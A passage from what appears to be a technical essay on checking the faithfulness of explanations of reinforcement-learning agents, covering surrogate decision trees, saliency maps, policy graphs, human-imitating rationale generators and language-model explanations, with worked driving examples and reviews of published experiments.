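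Eighty per cent still sounds respectable because the 980 unimportant states outweigh the 20 important ones. It is therefore worth reporting the 40 per cent on the important states separately, along with the score of a surrogate that always picks the most common action. The developer should also choose some critical states without consulting the agent's Q-values, such as every state with a person within ten metres, because the Q-values alone would give the pedestrian at the green light very little weight.

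The next test measures the surrogate's fidelity on failures. The developer collects episodes in which the agent crashed or scored badly, and checks whether the surrogate makes the same choices as the agent in the steps leading up to the failure. Fidelity matters most here for a developer looking for faults, yet failures may be a tiny share of the test states. An agent that crashes in one drive out of 100 will produce only about ten crashes in 1,000 drives, so the developer may have to set up dangerous situations. For a summary, the equivalent test is to check whether any clip shows a typical failure.

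The comparison should also look for failures that the surrogate has and the original network doesn't, because a surrogate can introduce its own faults. Bastani and colleagues found that their tree for simplified *Pong* could miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth. The original network did not fail in that case, so a developer who treated the tree as an account of the network would have looked for a bug that the network didn't have.

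The next check is whether the explanation adds anything to a description of the action. One practitioner told Wu and colleagues that the explanations were "just repeating what the agent has done in last few steps". A developer can check for this by writing down what an onlooker could see, such as "the car braked at a red light while someone was crossing", and then listing what the explanation predicts beyond that. If it predicts nothing more, it has added nothing. "It braked because of the red light" does add something, because it predicts that the car would also have stopped at the red light if no one had been crossing, and the developer can test that in the simulator.

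With the same check, a tester can find reasons that are present when an agent acts but don't fully explain the action. If an explanation says a game unit attacks "because it sees" an enemy, the tester can count how often the unit sees one and doesn't attack. If that happens often, the explanation has left out whatever determines whether the unit attacks.

The final test is to have the readable surrogate perform the task itself. A surrogate that agrees with the agent on most states but fails when it acts in the agent's place has left out something the task requires. Qian and colleagues also tried linear regression, which produces a single number that they rounded to the nearest action. In *RoadRunner*, a game with 18 actions, its return was close to zero, and in *LunarLander* its errors built up over an episode until the spacecraft crashed.

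Good performance shows only that a surrogate is competent. It may earn the same reward as the agent by behaving differently, as the right-hand walker in the corridor does, so this check comes last and can't replace the other three. A policy summary has no model to run, so only the first three checks apply to it.

### When the readable model is the policy

If a tree performs the task as well as the network, its developers can use the tree instead. The tree then chooses the actions itself, so it no longer has to be faithful to the network. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees to be used this way, which made it useful to find the fault in their *Pong* tree. They traced the fault to one bad region, added a single test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version would never lose the game. The proof took less than five seconds. They didn't attempt a similar proof for the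 network, and said they couldn't know whether the network had other faults.

In Atari *Pong*, finding how far a state can change before the agent's action changes took less than three seconds per state for the decision tree. For the neural network, a leading tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Researchers can also train a tree from the start, without copying a network. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, which a tree's yes-or-no tests don't allow. Silva and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues review, therefore replaced each test with a smooth curve between yes and no. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes (2023)* searches directly for the best tree and argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree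 pruning (2026)* keeps the copying step but then prunes the tree in stages, so developers can see how a complex tree becomes a minimal one.

It is less clear how to measure the result's readability. The pruning study describes counting leaves as a common method. Kohler and colleagues object to relying on a tree's size, because a person following one decision reads only one path through the tree. They translate every policy into plain Python code and measure how long the code takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and how many bytes it fills, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees scored as more readable than small neural networks on the first measure, but on the second, some networks scored as more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

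A computer calculates both measurements, so they can't detect a meaningless feature such as the one in the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree. Asking people can mislead in a different way. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out which action their tree would choose and scored the answers against the tree, which tests whether people can read the tree but not whether they understand the network behind it.

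Kohler and colleagues' results also show that a readable policy sometimes performs as well as a more complex one. In *LunarLander*, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in *Pong* only the simpler ones solved the game. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small network in *LunarLander* and a tree in *Pong*, so no single type of model is best for every game. For *Seaquest*, an Atari game whose states have 180 features, none of their readable policies reached the score they had set for solving it. In that case, a developer has to keep the large network and accept an incomplete explanation of it.

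Even a tree that controls the car directly may not show why the car follows a particular rule. It shows that the car brakes at red lights, but not that the designers set the penalty for running one at 20 points, or that a smaller penalty might have produced a different rule. To find the reason for the rule, a developer has to look at the rewards.

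## Checking whether an explanation holds in new situations

The checks for oversimplification compare an explanation with the agent in situations that the developer recorded or set up. The car will also reach junctions that nobody recorded. The explanation may be wrong there without warning, because a surrogate model returns an action for every state and a saliency method produces a map for every image, familiar or not.

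### New states, new tasks and new training algorithms

An explanation can fail on new states of the same task. For example, a surrogate fitted to drives through ordinary junctions may be wrong at a roundabout. To test for this, the developer leaves some roads out of the data used to fit the surrogate and then measures its fidelity on those roads.

A method can also fail on a new task, as one of the practitioners interviewed by Wu and colleagues found with Atari games. Each new game needs its own explanation, so a failure there is evidence against the method, not just one explanation. Evidence of success on new tasks is narrow, since Saulières counts 32 papers on saliency maps and notes that most of the experiments used games for one console, the Atari 2600.

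Finally, a method may stop working when developers train an agent for the same task with a different algorithm. HIGHLIGHTS needs Q-values, which some agents don't have. Saliency maps made by blurring need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so developers can apply them to any agent that plays from images, though the maps may be more informative for some agents than for others.

Qian and colleagues fitted surrogates to agents trained with DQN, which learns Q-values, and with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *RoadRunner*, they could not fit a logistic regression to the A2C agents because the recorded games contained only one distinct action. The same surrogate worked for the other agents in those games.

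### Too few examples and yes-or-no features

Wu and colleagues blamed the failures to transfer in their interviews on too few training examples in one case and a reliance on yes-or-no features in the other. The method that relies on yes-or-no features produces an abstract policy graph and comes from Topin and Veloso's *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Each circle in the graph stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike, together with the action it takes in them. Arrows give the probability of moving from one group to another. For the car, an arrow might lead from "road clear, keep speed" to "pedestrian ahead, brake". The method builds the graph in five steps:

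1. Collect recorded moves, and discard any in which the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Group the states by the action the policy takes in them.
3. Within each group, measure how much each feature affects the return the agent expects.
4. Split the group that has the most important feature into two, according to the value of that feature. Repeat until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
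5. Count how often the recorded moves lead from each group to each of the others.

The importance of a feature f in step 3 is

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1}$$

where q₀ and q₁ are the average expected returns in states where the feature is 0 and 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. Only the size of the result matters for the split.

Suppose the group contains green-light states in which the car keeps its speed. The car's estimated return is 9 if the crossing is empty and about 4 if there is a pedestrian, given an estimated 5 per cent chance of hitting her. If half the recorded states include a pedestrian, the feature's importance is about 2.5. If only one in 100 does, it is about 0.5. Topin and Veloso set the threshold at the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which is about 0.9 here. The method would therefore put the pedestrian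 states in a separate group in the first case and merge them with the empty crossings in the second. The agent is the same in both cases, but the second graph omits the pedestrian because the developer recorded too few states that include one.

Yes-or-no features are simple to split on. Once the method has split a group by whether a pedestrian is present, that feature is constant within both new groups and never needs another split. A distance in metres might need many splits, and somebody would have to choose where to make them. A developer can convert the distance into a yes-or-no feature, such as "pedestrian within ten metres", but if the agent responds to the time before a collision, that feature will group together states that the agent treats differently.

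Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task in which an agent assembles a product from other items. The task had 15 items, each present or absent, giving 32,768 possible states. They built graphs from part of the states and checked whether the graphs correctly identified which features mattered. The graphs were right more than 93 per cent of the time when built from 10 per cent of the states, and 98.7 per cent when built from 80 per cent. Predictions of the agent's actions several steps ahead stayed accurate when the outcomes of actions were certain, but gradually got worse when outcomes depended on chance.

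This is good evidence that the explanations transfer to new states of one task. But every feature of that task was binary by design, and the agent started from random states, so the missing states were probably similar to the recorded ones. The results are therefore little evidence of whether explanations would hold in Atari games, or for a self-driving car at its first roundabout.

### Fidelity in each setting

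Average fidelity can hide a surrogate's failure to transfer to new situations. Suppose a developer tests a surrogate on 1,000 states, 900 from familiar levels and 100 from new ones. It agrees with the agent in 95 per cent of the familiar states and 60 per cent of the new ones, so its average fidelity is 91.5 per cent. A second surrogate agrees in 91 per cent of the familiar states and 90 per cent of the new ones, for an average of 90.9 per cent. A developer who saw only the averages would choose the first, even though the second is much more accurate in new states.

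The developer should therefore report fidelity separately for each setting, with the number of states tested. With 100 new states, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points, even if the states are independent. Successive frames from a drive are nearly identical, so the real margin is wider. For the same reason, the developer should hold back whole drives or levels for testing instead of random frames. Otherwise, the "new" states will be a fraction of a second away from states the surrogate was trained on.

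Qian and colleagues report fidelity separately for each game and training algorithm, as does *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). These scores show whether a method works across tasks and algorithms, but a separate score on held-back levels is needed to show whether a particular surrogate works on new states.

How well an explanation matches an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on conditions. *xSRL* (2024) describes a method that explains an agent's behaviour with a graph and adds estimates of risk. When an attacker interfered with one agent, the share of actions that the graph matched fell to 42.8 per cent. *xSRL* attributes this to the agent's less consistent behaviour. That is plausible, but a low match rate can't show whether the agent became erratic or the graph left out a consistent response to the attack.

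Two recent experiments outside reinforcement learning changed the inputs in a more controlled way. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a model that explains a small network's internal signals by breaking them into components. As the inputs moved further from the explanation model's training data, its explanations became steadily less faithful. A version that adapted to the new inputs stayed almost as faithful as before.

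Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only data from the middle 80 per cent of incomes, and then trained a linear surrogate to copy it. Within that range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.20 higher than the network's. For the highest tenth of incomes, it was 0.09 lower, so the surrogate was no longer giving the same answers as the network it was supposed to explain.

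### From a highlighted patch to a testable claim

A saliency map doesn't choose an action, so it has no fidelity score of this kind. People have to interpret the map, and their interpretation may not hold in other situations.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to explain agents, making 46 claims in total. Every claim treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence.

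In one of those three, researchers suspected that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the path. The agent continued on its route without collecting the pellet. In another, they turned a triangular formation of enemies in *Space Invaders* upside down, and the agent repeated its old strategy and failed.

Other claims were impossible to test. One said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would show that the agent had *not* misunderstood. They proposed that researchers write their claims in a standard form:

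> {concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For the car, the explanation might be that pedestrians are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize people on the crossing and brakes when someone is there. A developer can test this by moving the pedestrian, changing her clothes or removing her, then checking both the saliency map and the braking.

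How the developer makes the change is important. Most saliency methods alter pixels, for instance by blurring a patch. The result is an image that the game could never produce, and the network's response to it may not be meaningful. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the state of the game, such as the position of a brick, and let the game draw the new image. They distinguished three kinds of intervention:

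| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise that a person can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the concept being tested | Reflecting the bricks from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and, by accident, the concept being tested | Teleporting the player to a new position |

Semantics-preserving interventions are the most useful for testing a claim. For example, if the agent has learned to recognize tunnels, a tunnel on the left should matter as much as one on the right.

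These tests are still uncommon. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims using agents trained with A2C and versions of the Atari games *Breakout* and *Amidar* whose game state they could edit. They made saliency maps in three ways: by measuring sensitivity to tiny pixel changes, by blurring patches, and by masking whole objects.

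In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a narrow tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The tunnel was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize tunnels and aim for them. If so, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. The tunnel's saliency depended on its position, so the general claim about tunnels was wrong.

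In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers tested the claim that the agent used the score to guide its route. They changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. In 50 games per condition, the agent earned different amounts of reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

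The losses suggest that the agent did respond to the score, so the highlighting had some basis. But the maps could not show which changes would do serious harm. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, but the figures in their appendix show that three were. The relationship is weak either way, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

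The last claim was that nearby enemies were more salient because the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, the object-based maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. The researchers then moved the enemies closer and further away, and found almost no effect on saliency.

In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship held for only one of the five, and weakly. Someone who had only watched the agent play would therefore have found some support for a claim that mostly failed this test.

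Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring ideas about an agent but can't confirm them. They studied one agent in each of two games, so they can't say how often claims based on the maps are wrong. But each claim they examined had seemed reasonable to someone watching the maps, so any such claim needs to be tested.

### How much the choice of saliency method matters

Different saliency methods can give different maps of the same decision. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that hide or blur parts of the image. The tests used DQN agents and 1,000 states from each of four games, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Breakout*, *Frostbite* and *Space Invaders*.

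Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful saliency map should change a great deal, because this erases what the agent learned about the game. Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. This method measures changes in the values of all the actions together. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on what the agent had learned.

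The next test began with a fully obscured image. The researchers uncovered the pixels 84 at a time, starting with the most salient, and recorded how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered. If a saliency map ranks the important pixels highest, the output should rise early.

They ran this test in four versions, replacing the obscured pixels with either black or random noise and measuring either the Q-value or the advantage, which is the value of an action relative to the value of the state. A Q-value can be high simply because the agent is in a good position, so a pixel may help the agent estimate how well the game is going without affecting which way it moves.

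No method did well in all four versions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, hiding patches in black scored 3.08 for Q-values when the test also used black, while random maps scored 0.53. When the test used noise, the same method scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Using grey patches instead raised the score on the noise test but lowered the score on the black test to about the level of random maps. The researchers had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find some that worked in every version.

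The best method also depended on the game. LIME, which divides the image into regions before hiding them, did best on most measures in *Breakout* but not in the other games. A developer who chose it based on *Breakout* could not assume it would do as well in another game.

In the benchmark, Huber and colleagues found that most methods regularly highlighted the score in *Amidar*, but they saw no such highlighting in maps from SARFA, a method designed to isolate what affects the chosen action. The score reflects how well the agent is doing, so it may be salient for the agent's estimate of future reward even when it has little to do with the next move. Before interpreting a map, a developer should check whether it shows what affects that estimate or what affects the choice of action.

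Researchers more often run the reverse test. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they commonly remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Huber and colleagues avoided this test because it is too similar to the way perturbation-based maps are made. Both tests use images that the game would never produce, so a good result doesn't show that a map will hold in a real new situation.

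### Agents trained in varied settings

Some agents may be easier to explain than others because of how they were trained. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied agents that play *CoinRun*, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They looked for readable features, internal signals that consistently respond to something a person can recognize, such as a coin or a buzzsaw.

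They trained two agents on each of seven collections of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged how many of the features in each agent were readable. These are the averages for four of the collections:

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

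Every agent succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on its training levels, so the weakness of the agents trained on 100 levels showed only on new levels. One of these agents appeared to have memorized how long each level took, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

The researchers suggest that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training settings are varied enough. They call this the diversity hypothesis and describe it as "highly unproven". Their judgements of readability were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features readable, while the other judged 8.75 per cent readable. The two could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear.

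Even tests on varied levels can fail to settle whether some explanations are right. In *CoinRun*, both a coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level. Suppose the agent's estimate of success should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The agent would behave almost identically with either network, but an explanation of the second would show the wall lowering the estimate. Only a level with a coin but no wall, or a wall but no coin, would distinguish the two networks.

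Hilton and colleagues also tested their explanations by changing the network. They edited it to remove a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the agent's failure rate from buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. The edited agent was evidently still detecting some buzzsaws in another way, so the explanation was correct but incomplete.

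### Is the explanation wrong, or the agent?

The tests by Atrey and colleagues depend on their assumption that an agent's policy "should be semantically invariant", meaning that it should respond in the same way when a change leaves the relevant concept intact. An agent trained on varied levels may do so, but one that has memorized its training levels may respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left. In that case, a saliency map that doesn't follow the tunnel would be accurate, and the fault would be in the agent.

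Memorization could also explain the result about enemies in *Amidar*. If the agent that Atrey and colleagues tested had memorized its moves, as Druce and colleagues' agent had, an enemy's distance might have made no difference to it. The maps would then be right, even though the claim that the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies would still be false.

A developer with an explanation that predicts actions can start by checking how well the agent performs in the altered situation and whether the explanation predicts what it does there.

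| In the altered situation | The explanation predicts the agent's actions | The explanation does not predict them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent performs well | Both have transferred | The explanation has failed to transfer |
| The agent performs badly | The agent has failed, and the explanation shows how | Both have failed |

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns part of this comparison into an automatic benchmark, using agents with different habits in *Crafter*, an open-world game that requires long-term planning. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and predicts what the agent will do in a state the explanation did not cover. The explanation scores well if the predictions are right. The model might guess correctly just from knowing how people play such games, so developers should also measure how well it predicts without the explanation.

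Saliency maps don't predict actions, so testing them takes a further intervention. In *Breakout*, a developer could fill the tunnel with bricks and see whether the agent's next move changes, once with the tunnel on the right and once with it on the left. If the move changes only when the tunnel is on the right, the agent has learned about tunnels only there, and the map correctly showed less saliency on the left. If the move changes equally on both sides but the saliency still fades on the left, the map is wrong. Atrey and colleagues' *Breakout* results cover the saliency but not the paddle's movement, so they can't settle whether the agent or the map was at fault.

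The developer can also change the agent and keep the same explanation method. If the map follows the tunnel in an agent trained with tunnels in many positions, the problem was probably in the original agent. If the map barely changes when the network has random parameters, the problem is in the method.

It helps to test an explanation method on a system whose workings are already known. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that nobody can confirm whether a map shows a deep network's real reason, because that reason is unknown. It offers a simulation of the Atari console as a test case, since every part of the console is known. A method that gives wrong answers there can't be trusted on an agent, though one that gives right answers might still fail on a neural network.

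Another test looks for faults in the agent itself. *ORCAID* (2026) fits a rule-based surrogate to the agent, then mirrors the rules to cover the opposite situation. For example, a rule for steering around an obstacle on the right becomes a rule for one on the left. The mirrored rule then overrides the agent in that situation. If the reward goes up, the agent was handling the mirrored situation badly. If it doesn't, the agent may be sound, or the original rule may be a poor copy of what the agent does in the original situation.

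Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory. If a tester moves a pedestrian halfway through a drive, the car still has information from earlier images that show her somewhere else, and it may be reacting to the contradiction. The tester should instead restart the drive with the pedestrian in her new position, so that the car's stored information is consistent with the new images.

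## Checking explanations learned from what people say

A program can learn to write rationales by imitating people, and anyone can read the results. The three practitioners who complained to Wu and colleagues about inconsistent explanations all used programs trained this way. Such a program writes what a sensible person might say about an action, so its sentences usually sound right whether or not they are faithful to the agent.

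### How to train a rationale generator

The method comes from research on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, collecting 225 moves with a spoken reason for each. The researchers turned these remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences from a move and the positions before and after it, and then trained a neural network on those sentences.

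Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network on people's own words. They collected more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players:

1. The player makes a move, and the game pauses for ten seconds.
2. The player explains the move aloud, and speech-recognition software writes the explanation down.
3. The player can correct the text straight away or while stepping through the moves after the game.
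4. The program stores each remark with the state of the game and the move.
5. The network learns to turn the state and the move into the remark.

The network is an encoder-decoder, a design common in machine translation. The encoder compresses the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into words, one at a time. The input describes the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. After training, the network can produce a sentence for any move by any player, human or not. For one move down the screen, it produced "I had to move back so that I do not fall off."

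Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions of their explanation model. The focused version received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, while the complete version received the whole board. The researchers had found that a reinforcement-learning agent could play well seeing only a limited window of the board, so the complete version could mention things that such an agent could not see.

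### What the *Frogger* studies measured

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues first tested whether the generated sentences suited the situation. They held back a fifth of the examples for each rule in the grammar, then checked whether the network's sentence matched the right rule. It did so 78 per cent of the time on a map with few obstacles, 69 per cent on a map with more, and 80 per cent on the most crowded map. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored between 17 and 20 per cent. Because the grammar came from human remarks, these scores measure agreement with people, and even a perfect score would not show why an agent made a move.

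The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. Participants watched three robots that performed the same task in the same way and differed only in how they explained their actions. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants found the rationales the most satisfying and the numbers the least.

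The 2019 study began with 128 people, who watched five clips of the frog making a move. Each clip came with a generated rationale, a random human remark, and a remark that three researchers had chosen as the best for that move. Participants rated the generated rationales above the random remarks but below the ones the researchers had chosen.

Another 65 people compared the focused and complete versions. They preferred the complete version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and 45 to 18 for explaining an unexpected action. They liked its detail and apparent long-term planning.

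However, the moves in the clips came from human players, who could see the whole board. A rationale about a distant log might have been true of those players but could not have been true of an agent that saw only part of the board. Neither study compared a rationale with an agent's actual reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent". They still expect rationales to provide some insight into why the agent acted, but their studies did not test this. Participants rated whether a rationale had helped them understand the agent's behaviour, but nobody checked whether their understanding was correct. One participant preferred the complete version because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning." But the sentence was a network's description of a human player's move, not an agent's reasoning.

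An agent's reasons may also be quite different from a player's. The 2017 paper notes that conventional reinforcement-learning algorithms do not learn to play *Frogger* the way people do.

### Two cars, one sentence

A rationale generator learns how likely people are to say a particular sentence about an action in a given state:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},s,a)$$

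Here s is the state, a is the action, and y₁ to yₘ are the words of the sentence. The formula does not include the policy π. Ehsan and colleagues describe their method as translating an agent's "internal state", but the inputs they list are facts about the game and the move, not the agent's calculations. If two agents take the same action in the same state, the generator has no information it could use to explain them differently.

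Suppose two teams train cars for the junction with the same rewards as before, but each team makes one mistake. The first team forgets the penalty for hitting someone, and the second forgets the penalty for running a red light. When the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, keeping speed is worth −9.9 to the first car and −0.9 to the second. Braking is worth about 3.1 to both, so both cars brake.

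For both cars, the generator produces "I braked because someone is crossing." This is true of the second car but not of the first, which would have braked at an empty crossing too. A developer can find the difference by changing the situation and seeing which car still brakes:

| Situation | First car (no penalty for hitting someone) | Second car (no penalty for red lights) | Original car (both penalties) |
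|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, pedestrian crossing | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Red light, empty crossing | Brakes | Keeps speed | Brakes |
| Green light, pedestrian crossing | Keeps speed | Brakes | Brakes |

When the developer removes the pedestrian, keeping speed has a value of 9 for the second car, so it drives on. The first car still brakes, but so does the original car, which does take pedestrians into account. Removing the pedestrian therefore doesn't show that the first car ignores pedestrians. To show that, the developer also has to put the pedestrian back and turn the light green. Keeping speed then has a value of 8.1 for the first car, and it drives on towards the pedestrian.

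The developer should write down what the rationale predicts before changing anything. Asking for a new rationale at the empty crossing wouldn't help, because the generator would probably produce "I stopped because the light was red". That fits the new situation, so the developer might never notice that the first rationale was wrong.

### Opposite actions and impossible reasons

Another test uses pairs of similar states in which the agent took opposite actions. The developer searches recorded drives for such pairs, generates a rationale for one state in each pair, and checks whether the stated reason also holds in the other state.

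For example, the original car brakes for a pedestrian at a green light when it estimates the risk of a collision at 10 per cent, but not at 5. "Because someone is crossing" is true in both states, so it can't explain why the car brakes in only one of them. A better explanation would mention the estimated risk, or whatever in the image changed the estimate. The developer can compare explanation methods by the share of pairs in which the rationale identifies a real difference.

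One of Wu and colleagues' practitioners noticed a pair like this during ordinary use, though a brittle agent can produce one too.

A developer can also look for reasons that the agent could not have had, starting with a list of what the agent receives as input, can remember and calculates. Any rationale that depends on something else is wrong as an account of the agent's decision. For instance, a *Frogger* agent that sees only the squares around it can't be reacting to a log on the far side of the river.

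Limits on what an agent computes are harder to judge. In one example, the complete version of the generator explained a move to the right as a way to be "more centered" and have more time to react to cars from either side. The agent that Ehsan and colleagues used to choose the size of the window looks up its Q-values in a table and does not predict where cars will come from. Squares near the centre may have higher Q-values because the agent had more time to react there in past attempts, so the explanation could correctly describe why the move helps without describing how the agent chose it.

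A developer who is unsure whether an agent uses some piece of information can change only that information and check whether the agent behaves differently. In the downhill-road case, the developer would change when the next traffic light turns green, then separately level the road. If only the slope affects the car's speed, the rationale about the light is false.

These tests take time, so a developer with thousands of rationales may want a rougher check first. One option is to rewrite the rationales as if-then rules and measure how often the rules correctly predict the agent's actions in new states. Rules that predict badly are unfaithful or incomplete, but good predictions don't distinguish the two cars at the red light unless the new states include some where the cars would act differently.

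### Language models that explain other agents

Large language models are trained on far more human text than the *Frogger* generator was. They can explain an agent's moves without training on its game, but their explanations also reflect assumptions about how a sensible agent would behave.

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. An engineer and a medic moved through 20 rooms to clear rubble and treat victims. The agents followed one of three strategies. "Exploit" agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, "explore" agents visited every room first, and "fixed" agents ignored both and followed a set route.

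The researchers gave a language model an agent's current situation and move, either alone, with samples of the agent's recorded behaviour, or with a path through a decision tree trained to copy the agent. The tests on the path check, for example, whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble.

In some states, the exploit and explore strategies lead to the same move, just as the two cars both brake at the red light. These are the shares of explanations that identified the right strategy in those states:

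| Information about the agent | Exploit agents | Explore agents |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current situation and move | 70% | 0% |
| Samples of recorded behaviour | 60% | 0% |
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |

Bayes' rule shows why the language model could not have worked out the strategy from the move alone:

$$\frac{P(\text{exploit}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{explore}\mid s,a)} = \frac{P(a\mid s,\text{exploit})}{P(a\mid s,\text{explore})}\times\frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{explore})}$$

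The left side gives the odds that the agent is exploiting rather than exploring, after an observer has seen its move. If both strategies always produce that move, the first fraction on the right is 1, so seeing the move doesn't change the odds. The observer then has only its prior expectation to go on, and the language model expected exploitation. A developer who had tested the model only on exploit agents would have thought its explanations fairly good.

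The samples of recorded behaviour contained evidence about the strategy, but the language model misidentified every explore agent. Each percentage is based on only 20 explanations, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 per cent, which would still be very poor.

Given samples of the fixed agents' behaviour, the language model correctly predicted their next move 65 per cent of the time, because the samples showed that the agents moved mainly north and south. But it never identified why they made the move. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that an explanation is right.

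The path through the decision tree helped because it depends on the agent's behaviour across many states. However, the tree is a surrogate model, so the explanation can be no more faithful to the agent than the tree is. Even with the path, only 35 per cent of explanations for explore agents in the ambiguous states identified the agent's exact goal.

Lu et al. (2025), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, found the same kind of bias in other tasks. Language models' existing beliefs about the best behaviour limited how well they understood what an agent actually did. The models showed more promise when they had a longer history of the agent's behaviour.

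### Why readers miss the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare explanations, collecting 1,106 responses. Each question showed an agent's move, what happened afterwards and two explanations, and participants chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations based on the decision path to those based on recorded samples, but did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones.

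Half of the explanations based on recorded samples contained hallucinations, meaning facts or reasoning that the language model had made up. The hallucinations had no significant effect on participants' preferences, even though participants could see what the agent did next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants either did not notice the hallucinations or did not think they made the explanations less helpful. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but either way, a developer would not have learned about the errors from a preference survey.

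The result partly answers a question that Ehsan and colleagues left open in 2017: how inaccurate could rationales become before people lost confidence in the robot?

Readers may also share the language model's assumptions. In a smaller study, ten people could ask the language model follow-up questions. They often expected agents to exploit, and they found the questions helpful mainly when the agent was exploring instead. People who expect an agent to exploit are likely to accept an explanation that wrongly says it is exploiting.

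Testing whether people can predict an agent's actions gives better evidence. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that people predicted an agent's future actions more accurately with explanations based on the decision path. They also compared generated explanations with correct ones, using agents with simple policies whose beliefs and goals they could read directly.

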